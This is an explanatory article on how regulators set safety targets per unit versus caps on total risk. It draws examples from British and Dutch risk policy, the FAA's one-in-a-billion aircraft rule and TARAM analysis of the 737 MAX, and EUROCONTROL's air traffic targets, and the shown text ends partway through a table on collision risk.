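# Per-Unit Risk Targets and Total Risk Budgets: Aviation, Nuclear Power, Siting and AI

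## What is the difference between a per-unit target and a total risk budget?

Regulators of dangerous technology usually set a safety target for one unit of activity, such as a reactor running for a year, an aircraft flying for an hour or a chemical plant on its site. The target is the highest accident rate, or the highest risk to a neighbour, that the regulator will tolerate from that unit. For example, the 1992 revision of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets the most that any member of the public should have to tolerate from a single large plant at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, with 1 in 100,000 as the benchmark for new nuclear stations.

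This is a per-unit target, and it does not depend on the number of plants. A total risk budget is a ceiling on the expected harm, or the accident frequency, of all the units together (the fleet). Dividing that ceiling among the units is called allocation. For a fleet of fixed size, the two approaches are equivalent: a hundred plants at 1 in 10,000 each make a total of 1 in 100. If the fleet grows, the total rises under a per-unit target, whereas under a budget the total stays capped and each unit's share shrinks.

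The difference has come up in several fields. Air traffic control planners included traffic growth in some of their targets, nuclear specialists argued over what a per-reactor target meant for a large fleet, and AI developers now assess severe risks mostly one model at a time.

### Rate, exposure and the expected number

The rate, r, is the number of accidents per unit of activity. Exposure, E, is the amount of activity, measured in flight hours, reactor-years or hours of use. Their product, r × E, is the expected number of accidents. It is an average, so it can be a fraction.

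If each machine-year carries a small chance r of an accident, the chance of getting through E machine-years without one is (1 − r)^E, which is very close to exp(−r × E). The chance of at least one accident is therefore about 1 − exp(−r × E). Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch industrial and flood policy, uses the general formula behind this, the Poisson distribution. The distribution gives the probability of any given number of accidents in a year from the expected number. It assumes that the accident rate is steady and that one accident doesn't change the chance of another.

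Suppose a type of machine has a target of one accident per 10,000 machine-years, and every machine exactly meets it. A hundred machines running for 40 years make 4,000 machine-years, so the expected number of accidents is 0.4 and the chance of at least one is 33%. A thousand machines running for the same period make 40,000 machine-years, so the expected number rises to 4 and the chance of at least one to 98%. Each machine is as safe as before, so inspecting them one by one would not reveal the increase in total risk.

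TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives an example with the same structure, but counts deaths instead of accidents. A car has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing a death through technical failure. If 1,000 people in the Netherlands buy it, that comes to 0.01 deaths a year, and hardly anyone will notice. If 10 million people buy it, the public may well refuse to accept the resulting 100 deaths a year, even though the risk to an individual has not changed.

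### Three policies for a growing fleet

As a fleet grows, a regulator can hold the accident rate per machine constant, hold the yearly count of accidents constant, or reduce the count. The expected yearly count is the rate times the number of machines. If the fleet grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is (1 + g)^t times its original size, and the rate must fall to 1/(1 + g)^t of its starting value to keep the expected count constant. At 5% annual growth, the fleet is 2.65 times as large after 20 years, so the rate must fall to about 38% of its starting value, a reduction of 4.8% a year. To halve the count over the same period, the rate must fall to 19% of its starting value, a reduction of about 8% a year.

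For a fleet that starts at 1,000 of the invented machines, with 0.1 expected accidents a year, and grows at 5% to some 2,650, the policies lead to these results:

| Policy | Permitted rate per machine-year after 20 years | Expected accidents a year after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the rate | 1 in 10,000 | 0.27 |
| Hold the yearly count | 1 in 26,500 | 0.10 |
| Halve the yearly count | 1 in 53,000 | 0.05 |

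A per-unit target keeps the allowed accident rate per machine constant until somebody revises it. The simplest total budget keeps the total number of accidents per year constant, but how strict it is depends heavily on the year in which the regulator starts counting. If the regulator froze the total when a technology had only ten machines in service, the machines would have to be a thousand times safer by the time there were 10,000 of them. The ceiling for a young technology therefore has to come from a judgement about how many accidents society will tolerate, rather than from the count in its first years.

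### One neighbour and the whole country

Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one person at a given place. TU Delft calculates it as the probability of an accident times the probability that such an accident would kill a person at that place. Dutch practice assumes that the person is always there and has no protection. The figure therefore doesn't depend on who is actually there, and planners can map it as contours around a plant. Under the rules that Jongejan examined, authorities refused a permit if hospitals, schools or all but the sparsest housing would have been inside the contour for a 1 in a million chance of death a year.

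Such a limit protects the person next door, and a new plant 100 kilometres away adds nothing to her risk, though the risks can add up where several hazards share a district. The expected number of deaths nationally still grows with the number of plants. Suppose 1,000 people live around each plant, each with exactly a 1 in a million chance of being killed by it in a year. The expected deaths are 0.1 a year with 100 plants and 1 a year with 1,000 plants, although each neighbour's risk is the same in both cases. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand write the same sum as an integral, in which the expected number of deaths a year equals the individual risk at each point times the population density there, added up over the whole area.

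Societal risk can mean that expected number, but more often means the frequency of accidents that kill many people at once. Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant (2010) explain in *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* that a limit on individual risk cannot keep such accidents rare. A single explosion or gas cloud may reach well beyond the contour and kill many people in streets where everyone's individual risk is low.

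The usual way to show societal risk is an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, with both axes on logarithmic scales. A regulator can then draw a limit line of the form C/N^α and ask that the curve stay below it. If α is 1, accidents with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, and if α is 2, a hundred times rarer. The Dutch line for hazardous plants was 0.001/N² a year, which allowed a plant an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years and an accident with 100 or more deaths once in 10 million years.

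That line applied to each plant separately, so it was a per-unit target even though it concerned societal risk. If 1,000 plants each had exactly the risk it allowed, the country could expect an accident with ten or more deaths once a century. With 4,000 plants, it could expect one every 25 years.

Limits on individual risk can fail to reveal a large total risk across many sites, as British figures show. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that HSE's planning advice was based on individual risk and took no account of how many people already lived around a site. When HSE estimated societal risk for the roughly 1,400 British sites under the major-accident regulations, about 50 exceeded its criterion of an accident harming 50 or more people once in 5,000 years. Even if each of those 50 sites had only met the criterion, together they would average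 one such accident a century, and their estimated risk was higher than that. The estimates are rough.

A per-unit target and a total risk budget can rank the same two cases in opposite order. Jongejan compares two 25-kilometre routes for dangerous goods under a Dutch rule that set an FN line for every kilometre. Every kilometre of the first route just meets the line, while one kilometre of the second exceeds it fivefold and the other 24 carry little risk. The first route passes and the second fails, although the second has the lower total risk. The outcome of a per-unit test also depends on what counts as a unit. Jongejan notes that an owner might split a large plant into smaller ones to get under a per-plant line, and that a Dutch provision that had worked against this lapsed in 2004.

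### What shared causes change

A fleet's expected number of accidents is the sum of its units' expected numbers, even if all the units fail on the same day. But the chance of at least one accident and the number of accidents in the worst year depend on whether failures are independent.

The 1,000 machines above had a 98% chance of at least one accident in 40 years if they failed independently. If they can instead fail only through a hidden fault they all share, which strikes once in 10,000 years on average, each machine still meets its target, and the expected number of accidents over 40 years is still 4. But the chance of any accident in that time drops to 0.4%, and if the fault does strike, it causes 1,000 accidents at once. The regulator will almost certainly see 40 years without an accident and learn very little about the risk from them.

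Uncertainty about a shared design has a similar effect. Suppose engineers think it 90% likely that each machine fails once in 100,000 years, and 10% likely that it fails about once in 1,100. The average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000 per year, and the expected number of accidents is still 4. The chance of at least one accident drops to about 40%, but in the bad case about 36 accidents are expected.

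A real example is flooding in the Dutch lowlands, which consist of dike rings, areas enclosed by flood defences and high ground. The 1953 storm breached the defences at about 140 points, in roughly ten of the present rings. Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant illustrate the effect of joint flooding with two rings, each with a flood probability P and N deaths if it floods. If the two never flood together, there is a probability 2P of N deaths. If they always flood together, there is a probability P of 2N deaths. Expected deaths are 2 × P × N either way, and a limit line with α = 1 is equally strict in both cases. With α = 2, P must be half as large for the joint flood to meet the limit. For their national estimate, the three first added the rings' curves, assuming that no two rings could flood at once. They then sorted the rings into five water systems and cautiously assumed that everything within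 a system floods together, which shifted the national curve towards larger death tolls.

Engineers meet the same problem inside a single plant. HSE pointed out that spare copies of a component give no protection against a design fault, because every copy has it. Independently designed backups give more protection, but in software experiments, separate designers sometimes made similar mistakes. A fleet built to one design has the same weakness on a larger scale, so a limit on the expected number of accidents needs to be paired with a limit on how much can go wrong in one event.

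### The case for per-unit targets

The most obvious good reason per-unit targets have survived is that people can check them. HSE wanted a definite standard wherever a risk could be quantified, and accepted that a fixed standard may have to be based on what inspectors can measure accurately and therefore enforce. An operator can examine its own plant, and an inspector can withhold its licence. But no single operator controls a national total, so it is not obvious who should lose a licence if the country exceeds it.

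A total is also harder to estimate. Jonkman, Jongejan and Maaskant report that calculated risk contours for industrial plants could differ by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the analyst's judgement, so the Dutch authorities prescribed one model for everyone. A common model allows a fair comparison between plants even if its results are all wrong by the same factor of ten, but the sum of a thousand such results is also wrong by a factor of ten.

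A uniform target also treats operators equally. The last to arrive meets the same standard as the first, and no firm's obligations change because a competitor has built something. Jongejan accepts limits on individual risk as a way to stop a few people from carrying a disproportionate share, but he thinks the appeal to equality fails for societal risk, where the aim is to get the most safety for the money. Reducing risk costs far more at some sites than at others, and identical limits ignore this. His objection is strong as economics, but it is a weaker answer to a newcomer who asks why its plant must be safer than an existing one nearby.

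The strongest consideration is that benefits grow with the fleet too. Ten times as many plants produce roughly ten times as much, and if the risk was worth running for the first plant, it is hard to see why it would not be worth running for the tenth. Jongejan similarly argues that large gains can justify a relatively high risk. New units may also replace something more dangerous, so that total deaths fall even though the units themselves have more accidents. HSE made a related point when it advised people who avoid one risk to consider which other risk they are choosing instead.

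For car crashes and other accidents that society can absorb one at a time, weighing benefit against harm unit by unit seems about right. HSE itself doubted that this reasoning extends to the largest accidents. It thought that hardly any benefit would persuade people to accept a major disaster that was certain to happen, unless the benefit was escaping an even greater misfortune. People accept such a hazard because the chance is remote, but if the risk per unit stays fixed, enough growth in the number of units makes a disaster likely.

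## Does the one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft design take account of fleet size?

Under a well-known per-unit target, any airliner system failure that would normally destroy the aircraft should have a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The target is the same whether a type sells 20 aircraft or 10,000. But the regulation behind it refers to the whole fleet of a type, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considers the number of aircraft when it assesses a defect found in service.

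### Where the figure comes from

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the safety rule for aircraft systems, includes a short history of the one-in-a-billion figure. In the 1960s, the British regulators certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that hazards in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, and concluded that such hazards should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

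To check a design against that limit, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities, which the regulators found impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning states such as a total loss of flight control that would kill several people. Each condition got an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

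The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. Its current terms match those in AMC 25.1309, the equivalent guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and the values have not changed since Concorde.

This derivation uses the amount of traffic only in the first step, where the regulators divided accidents by hours flown, which removes the effect of growth. The second step uses the share of accidents from one kind of cause, and the third uses the number of failure conditions on one aircraft, neither of which depends on how many aircraft are flying. The regulators divided the total risk of a single flight hour among causes, rather than the risk of the whole fleet.

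The FAA does not treat 10⁻⁹ as a goal for the accident rate, and meeting it is not enough to get a design approved. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, and the FAA won't accept a calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### The definition in words

The one-in-a-billion figure appears only in guidance. The regulation requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", which it defines as not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type. The next category down, "extremely remote", covers failures that may occur a few times in that combined life.

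Unlike the number, this definition takes account of total flight hours. If a manufacturer builds more aircraft of a type, or airlines fly them for longer, the fleet flies more hours over which the failure should not be expected. A strict reading would therefore require a lower probability of failure per hour for a type that sells well.

The FAA's original aim was broader still, to make catastrophic failures so unlikely that nobody would expect one on any airliner the standard covers. But in practice it rules on one application at a time, so a manufacturer has to show this only for its own type, however many types there are.

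### A small fleet and a large one

Two invented fleets show how far the number can diverge from the definition. The first, like a modest type of the 1970s, has 200 aircraft that each fly 2,500 hours a year for 20 years. The second, like a modern best-seller, has 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. In both, every failure condition has a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

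| | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours over the fleet's life | 10 million | 900 million |
| Expected failures, one condition | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Chance of at least one failure, one condition | 1% | 59% |
| Expected failures, 100 conditions | 1 | 90 |

In the small fleet, a single condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 1% chance of ever happening, which fits the definition of a failure that nobody anticipates. In the large fleet, the same condition is more likely than not to happen. Under the FAA's guidance, a result up to three times the limit can also count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. At 3 × 10⁻⁹, the chance in the large fleet is 93%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a probability per hour of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹, some 90 times lower than the rule of thumb.

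The definition does not limit the total number of catastrophic failures either, because it applies to each failure condition separately. If each of 100 conditions had a 1% chance of occurring during a fleet's life, the expected number of catastrophic failures would be one.

The 10⁻⁹ limit would permit the 90 failures in the table, but that figure is a poor forecast because it assumes an aircraft with 100 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable, and it credits that safety to fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well as the calculations. So the good record of large fleets is weak evidence that 10⁻⁹ alone would be strict enough for them.

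### Counting the fleet after certification

Different calculations apply to defects found in aircraft already in service. For a long time, the FAA had no formal method for judging most defects in airliners. Its engineers relied on their own judgement and, "very loosely", on the certification guidance, according to the FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. In 2011 the agency introduced the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). It published a draft revision for comment in 2025, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from MARPA, a trade association for makers of aircraft parts.

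The draft, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, gives this formula for a defect that is equally likely to show itself at any age:

Fleet risk = F × (U × Σ × T) × CP × FIR × EO

F is how often the defect shows itself per flight hour. The bracket gives the exposure in flight hours, based on the hours each aircraft flies per day (U), the number of aircraft (Σ) and the number of days (T). CP is the probability that the defect then leads to a given kind of accident. FIR is the number of deaths per person on board in such an accident, and EO is the number of people the aircraft carries. The result is the expected number of deaths over the remaining life of the fleet if nobody corrects the defect. Without EO, the formula gives "weighted events", each roughly equivalent to an accident that kills everyone on board.

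The fleet in this formula can be much larger than the one now flying. Engineers count every model that shares the defect, and they include aircraft not yet built unless the manufacturer is expected to correct the defect in production. When they have no better information, they assume that aircraft retire at 35 years. For parts that wear out, they replace the constant rate with a failure probability that rises with each aircraft's age, and add up the probabilities across the fleet.

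A second calculation, F × CP × FIR, leaves out exposure and gives the risk to one person per flight hour. The FAA looks at both results when it decides whether a defect is a safety issue:

| Measure, if nobody corrects the defect | Guideline value | Changes with fleet size? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life (aircraft carrying 150 or more) | 3 | Yes |
| Weighted events over the fleet's remaining life (smaller aircraft) | 0.02 | Yes |
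| Risk of death to one person per flight hour | 10⁻⁷ | No |

The two fleet guidelines match for an aircraft that carries 150 people, since three deaths are 2% of those on board.

For all but the smallest fleets, the fleet guideline is the stricter one. Suppose every occurrence of a defect kills everyone on board. At 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the fleet reaches 0.02 weighted events after 200,000 hours, or about a year of flying for 67 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. At 10⁻⁹, the certification figure, it takes 20 million hours. The small fleet above would stay within the guideline, with 0.01 weighted events, but the large one would reach 0.9, which is 45 times the guideline. A failure that only just met the certification figure could therefore count as a safety issue later because the type had sold well. The FAA tells its engineers not to use TARAM to reopen a certification decision,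 so this comparison is purely arithmetical, but it does show that the agency applies a much stricter standard per hour to a large fleet once a defect is known.

While a fix is on its way, the guidelines also call for the fleet to stay below the same 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events. The limit drops to 1 death or 0.0067 weighted events if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight. Engineers work out how many days the fleet can fly before it reaches the limit, and a larger fleet reaches it sooner. The FAA also advises considering urgent action if the risk to one person is above 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, and keeping aircraft out of commercial passenger service if it is above 10⁻⁵.

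For an aircraft built abroad, the authority in the country of design, such as EASA for an Airbus, has the main responsibility for correcting defects. The FAA can still run a TARAM analysis, and it then counts the affected aircraft worldwide.

This comes close to a total risk budget, but only for one defect at a time. Fifty uncorrected defects, each just under 0.02 weighted events, would add up to about one expected accident that kills everyone on board. The guidelines are also not binding. The FAA describes them as an aid to judgement that neither limits nor requires action, although risk should be the main consideration.

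### The 737 MAX estimate

The FAA used TARAM after a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, a flight-control system that pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes the risk assessment that the FAA prepared on 3 December. The agency estimated what would happen if MCAS was not fixed and the only protection was the emergency directive it had already issued to operators.

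The FAA's risk assessment for the 737 MAX estimated 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The House committee says the FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years, and that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake. The FAA also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. The Columbian instead gives the lifetime as 30 to 40 years, and Good Morning America as about 45.

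The two kinds of guideline lead to opposite conclusions about this estimate. The fleet total of 15.4 crashes was 770 times the guideline of 0.02. But 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years at an assumed 3,000 hours a year make 432 million flight hours, so the average rate was about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per flight hour, roughly a third of the 10⁻⁷ guideline for the risk to one person. The rate would still be below that guideline if each aircraft flew half as many hours. An assessment based only on the average risk per flight hour could therefore have passed the aircraft, though TARAM lets engineers use a higher figure if some flights are more dangerous than others.

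The same crash rate produces fewer crashes while the fleet is still small. It means a crash about every two years with 4,800 aircraft, but only about every 24 years with the 387 that Boeing had delivered by March 2019. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, and 387 aircraft flying for seven months at that rate would have about 0.024 expected crashes. That is slightly above the general guideline for the period before a fix, and more than three times the stricter one in the 2025 draft. The small short-term figure may help explain why the FAA let the aircraft keep flying, but the agency's head told the committee it was because the FAA had not known the root cause of the accident. As the committee pointed out, he later acknowledged in writing that the agency knew after the crash about the faulty sensor and its effect on MCAS.

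An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, about three months after the assessment. At the estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%. The estimate was probably too low, although the crash could have been very bad luck. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought the assumption about pilots far too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, while the FAA expects in its guidance that pilots will recognise and react to such a condition in four. The estimate is proportional to the share of pilots who fail to react, so if that share had been 10 in 100, the estimate would have been 154 crashes.

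A fleet-wide risk estimate is therefore only as reliable as the failure rate used to calculate it. A National Academies expert committee warned in *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) that decisions could go wrong if analysts did not state how uncertain that rate was. The committee found no explicit FAA guidance on how such uncertainty should affect decisions, and learned that the agency had only one recognised expert on the method. In the 2025 draft, the FAA recommends repeating uncertain calculations with high and low values, but tells engineers not to inflate their estimates to be cautious, because that could divert resources from other defects.

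Rates are especially hard to estimate for failures that have never happened. One method the FAA suggests is to divide 0.693 by the hours flown so far, which gives the rate at which the fleet would have had an even chance of avoiding the failure. A fleet would have to fly 693 million hours without the failure before this estimate fell to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The small fleet above would retire after 10 million hours, so its estimate could not fall below about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

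## How did air traffic control targets allow for traffic growth?

Europe's air traffic planners decided that the yearly number of accidents must not rise, however much traffic grew. They then used a traffic forecast to turn that number into a rate per flight hour, whereas the design rule for aircraft starts from a rate.

Air traffic management (ATM) consists of the controllers, procedures and equipment that guide aircraft and keep them apart. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1998), EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates ATM in Europe, created a board in December 1997 to write a long-term plan, the ATM Strategy for 2000+. It released a proposed edition in May 1998. One of the strategy's objectives was to prevent any increase in the number of accidents caused by ATM. This is a total risk budget for European air traffic, with the past number of accidents as its ceiling.

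### From a yearly count to a rate per flight hour

A continental accident count is of little use to an engineer designing a radar display, so EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), known as ESARR 4, sets a target level of safety, the highest accident rate that the system may be designed to have. Air traffic management (ATM) may contribute directly to no more than 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour, or 2.31 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. Together, these figures imply an average flight of about an hour and a half. ESARR 4 is one of a set of requirements that supplement the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. ICAO describes these requirements as a safety baseline for the whole region.

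A direct contribution means that at least one ATM event was in the chain of causes and that the accident would not have happened without it. Accidents include those that cause death, serious injury or major damage to the aircraft. The target covers commercial flights by aeroplanes heavier than 2.25 tonnes.

EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) sets out how the figure came about, so that individual countries can repeat the calculation:

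1. Take the average number of accidents a year over a past period. EUROCONTROL used 1988 to 1999.
2. Multiply it by the share of accidents to which ATM contributed directly. EUROCONTROL used 2%.
3. Forecast the number of flight hours in the target year, 2015.
4. Divide the result of the second step by the forecast.

Some invented inputs show the calculation at work. Suppose Europe had 12.5 accidents a year. With a share of 2%, ATM contributed directly to 0.25 a year, or one every four years. If planners expect 16 million flight hours in 2015, the target is

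0.25 / 16,000,000 ≈ 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour

If traffic in the past period averaged 8 million flight hours a year, the past rate was 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, and the target requires that rate to halve. The halving is due entirely to the forecast that traffic will double.

The 2% share was partly a judgement, and a share of 1% would have halved the permitted rate. According to EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* (2005), experts decided how large a direct contribution from ATM would be acceptable, and the agency then checked their answer against 20 years of records. It did not want to rely on the records alone because they could make ATM look safer than it was, which would have led to a very demanding target.

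The target applies to ATM as a whole, so someone has to divide it among hazards and equipment. EUROCONTROL warned that people could "unscrupulously" split the system into parts and apply the full limit to each one. With ten parts, the total allowed would be 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per flight hour. Dividing a chemical plant to stay under a per-plant limit exploits the same loophole. ESARR 4 doesn't prescribe how to divide the target, partly because there was no reliable model of how particular failures lead to accidents.

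Brüggen's *Safety Risk Assessment Process for multi-ANSP changes* describes a later scheme from FABEC, a group of central European states that manage their airspace jointly. The scheme assumes 100 hazards for each air traffic unit, the same round number that the Concorde regulators chose for failure conditions. For the worst effects in the air, it allows each hazard about 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which gives a total of about 10⁻⁸, somewhat stricter than ESARR 4.

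### One target for Europe and others for its states

Under EUROCONTROL's method, a country calculates a figure from its own accidents and traffic forecast, then compares it with the European target. For example, two hypothetical countries might each expect a million flight hours in 2015. The first has averaged 0.02 ATM-related accidents a year, so its own figure is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. This is looser than the European target of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸, so the country has to adopt the European figure, and its permitted number of accidents drops to 0.0155 a year. The second has averaged 0.01 a year, which gives 1 × 10⁻⁸. It can keep this stricter figure or adopt the European one, which would allow its accidents to rise by 55%.

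If every country used 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ as its target and traffic matched the forecast, the European total would stay at its ceiling. Countries with poor records would have to improve, and those with good records could let their accident rates rise somewhat. But EUROCONTROL notes that some countries took the strategy as a promise that accidents would not increase in their own territory. Such a country can't adopt a European target that is looser than its own. If enough countries take this view, the European total falls below the ceiling.

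The calculation barely works for a small country, because a count of zero accidents would give a target of zero. At a rate of 0.0155 accidents a year, the chance of having none from 1988 to 1999 is 83%. EUROCONTROL advised countries without recorded accidents to look in ICAO's database and, if they found nothing there, to use the European rate. Countries whose accidents showed no direct ATM contribution could use the European share of 2%. The agency presented the method as optional guidance and did not recommend it as best practice.

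### What happens when the forecast is wrong or runs out

A higher traffic forecast makes the target stricter, because planners divide the ceiling on accidents by the forecast traffic to get the permitted rate. For countries with no forecast of their own, EUROCONTROL offered growth scenarios of 2.5%, 3.6% and 4.7% a year and suggested using the highest unless a country could justify another. From 2003 to 2015, traffic would grow by 34% in the lowest scenario and 74% in the highest, so using the highest instead of the lowest reduces the permitted rate by more than a fifth. If traffic then grows more slowly than forecast, a system that meets the target will have fewer accidents than the ceiling allows.

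This seems to have happened. FABEC's scheme, converted to accidents per flight with a direct ATM contribution, is about four times looser than ESARR 4. Brüggen attributes a factor of two of this difference to ESARR 4 expecting too much traffic. FABEC allowed for only 16% growth between 2007 and 2018. At 5.3% a year, a rate EUROCONTROL used in other work, traffic would grow 76% in 11 years.

The target does not guarantee any limit on the total number of accidents once traffic exceeds the forecast for 2015. EUROCONTROL (2016) expected flights in Europe to grow by about 2.1% a year from 2018 to 2022. At that pace, a fixed hourly rate would permit 23% more accidents after ten years. However, the forecast for 2015 was too high, so traffic will take longer to exceed it. If the forecast was double the actual traffic, traffic growing at 2.1% a year would take another 33 years to reach it.

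To keep the count constant indefinitely, planners have to recalculate the target with new forecasts. EUROCONTROL promised to test its assumptions periodically, but not to change the figure so often that it became a "moving target". Air traffic systems take years to design and stay in use for a long time, so suppliers need to know which standard will apply.

EUROCONTROL's *Draft Advisory Material for the Establishment of a Risk Classification Scheme* (2008) proposed a compromise, with a new maximum of 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour for 2020 and a review every five years. Each state would be expected to divide this maximum among its traffic or its organisations. The draft was part of work for the European Commission, which had adopted the requirements of ESARR 4 into EU law but left out the numbers because they did not seem mature enough. Traffic growth alone would not have made the target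 so strict, since traffic would have had to grow by 55% between 2015 and 2020 to lower the rate from 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁸ with the same permitted number of accidents.

### A second derivation with different data

A single figure for all of ATM is also too coarse for someone designing a new landing procedure. EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft method for navigation projects, derives separate targets for each type of accident and phase of flight, then adds them up and compares the total with ESARR 4.

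The analysts began with 129 fatal accidents to large Western-built jets worldwide between 1990 and 2002, in 207 million flights. They kept the 65 accidents of types that air traffic management can significantly influence. In 34 of these, the crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground or water. Another 20 were landing accidents, and only three were mid-air collisions.

They next estimated the rates for Europe in 2004. For example, they roughly halved the worldwide rate of controlled flight into terrain because it had been falling, and then multiplied it by 0.72 because Europe had fewer such accidents per flight than the world as a whole. To keep the number of accidents from rising, they reduced all the rates by 5.3% a year until 2015, in line with the high traffic forecast. This brought them down to 55% of their 2004 values. (Exact compensation for growth of 5.3% a year would have been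 57%.)

ESARR 4 counts both fatal and non-fatal accidents, but only those to which ATM contributed directly. The analysts therefore scaled each fatal accident rate up to cover all accidents, then multiplied it by ATM's estimated share, which ranged from an assumed 1% for landing accidents to 72% for mid-air collisions. The total was 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour.

This is 1.6 times the ESARR 4 figure, which EUROCONTROL considered good agreement given the uncertainties. The two calculations used different accidents and forecasts, and ESARR 4 applied one ATM share to every type of accident. But much of the gap comes from taxiway collisions, which make up about half of the 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ even though none of the 129 fatal accidents was a taxiway collision. The analysts estimated the risk as equivalent to 0.7 fatal cases over the period, multiplied it by 97 to include non-fatal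 collisions and assigned 10% of the result to ATM. Without taxiway collisions, the total would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, below the ESARR 4 figure.

EUROCONTROL called lowering every target at the same pace a very coarse approach, and thought it very unlikely to be the best way to manage risk. Landing procedures are an example. Ground equipment gives pilots an electronic glide path to the runway on a precision approach, but not on a non-precision one. Only about 8% of approaches were non-precision, but they accounted for 33 of the 39 fatal accidents in which a jet hit the ground on final approach or crashed on landing. More glide-path equipment might therefore save more lives than further improvements to precision approaches, which are already much safer. Lowering every target equally would keep total risk from rising, but would probably cost more than necessary.

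### ICAO's targets for mid-air collisions

ICAO has a separate target for collisions between aircraft en route. EUROCONTROL gives it as 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour for each of the three dimensions in which controllers and procedures keep aircraft apart (vertically, sideways and along their route), for a total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

This is almost the same number as in ESARR 4, but the two targets cover different accidents. ICAO's target concerns fatal mid-air collisions and includes more than the traditional ATM causes. ESARR 4 covers accidents of every type, fatal or not, to which ATM directly contributed. The navigation study also counts a collision between two large jets as two fatal accidents, which it describes as normal aviation practice, whereas EUROCONTROL's guidance for states counts a collision as one accident that can involve several aircraft. Comparing such targets without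 checking the counting convention can produce an error of a factor of two.

Because each dimension has a fixed share of the permitted risk, planners who want to reduce the vertical spacing between aircraft can check the vertical risk alone. But as with the Dutch limit for each kilometre of a route, airspace can exceed the limit for one dimension and still be within the permitted total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. For example, risks of 8 × 10⁻⁹ in one dimension and 2 × 10⁻⁹ in each of the other two add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸.

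Like any fixed rate, ICAO's target does not account for traffic growth. EUROCONTROL also points out that ICAO's targets often rely on worldwide accident history and assumptions that are not always documented or valid everywhere.

Planners can tighten a target by extrapolating a falling accident rate, but this keeps the number of accidents from rising only if the rate falls as fast as traffic grows. In the navigation study's data, the overall fatal accident rate fell by about 4.5% a year. If that continued, accidents would fall by about 1% a year with traffic growth of 3.7%, and rise by about 0.6% a year with growth of 5.3%. Planners can instead divide a fixed number of accidents by forecast traffic. The resulting target does not depend on past progress, but engineers may not be able to achieve it.

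### Why collisions are harder to hold down

A collision involves two aircraft, so the number of possible collisions depends on the number of pairs. With n aircraft in the same airspace, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to n²/2 when n is large. Tripling the traffic from 20 aircraft to 60 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 1,770, or about ninefold. If every pair has the same small chance of meeting, the number of encounters rises roughly with the square of traffic.

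For a target per flight hour, growth is therefore a double difficulty. When traffic triples, the target has to fall to a third of its old value to hold the yearly count. Meanwhile, the collision rate per flight hour in an unchanged system triples, because each aircraft has three times as many others to avoid. The system has to become nine times better at preventing an encounter from ending in a collision:

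| Traffic in the same airspace | Encounters a year | Collisions per flight hour, unchanged system | Rate per flight hour that holds the yearly count | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | Fourfold |
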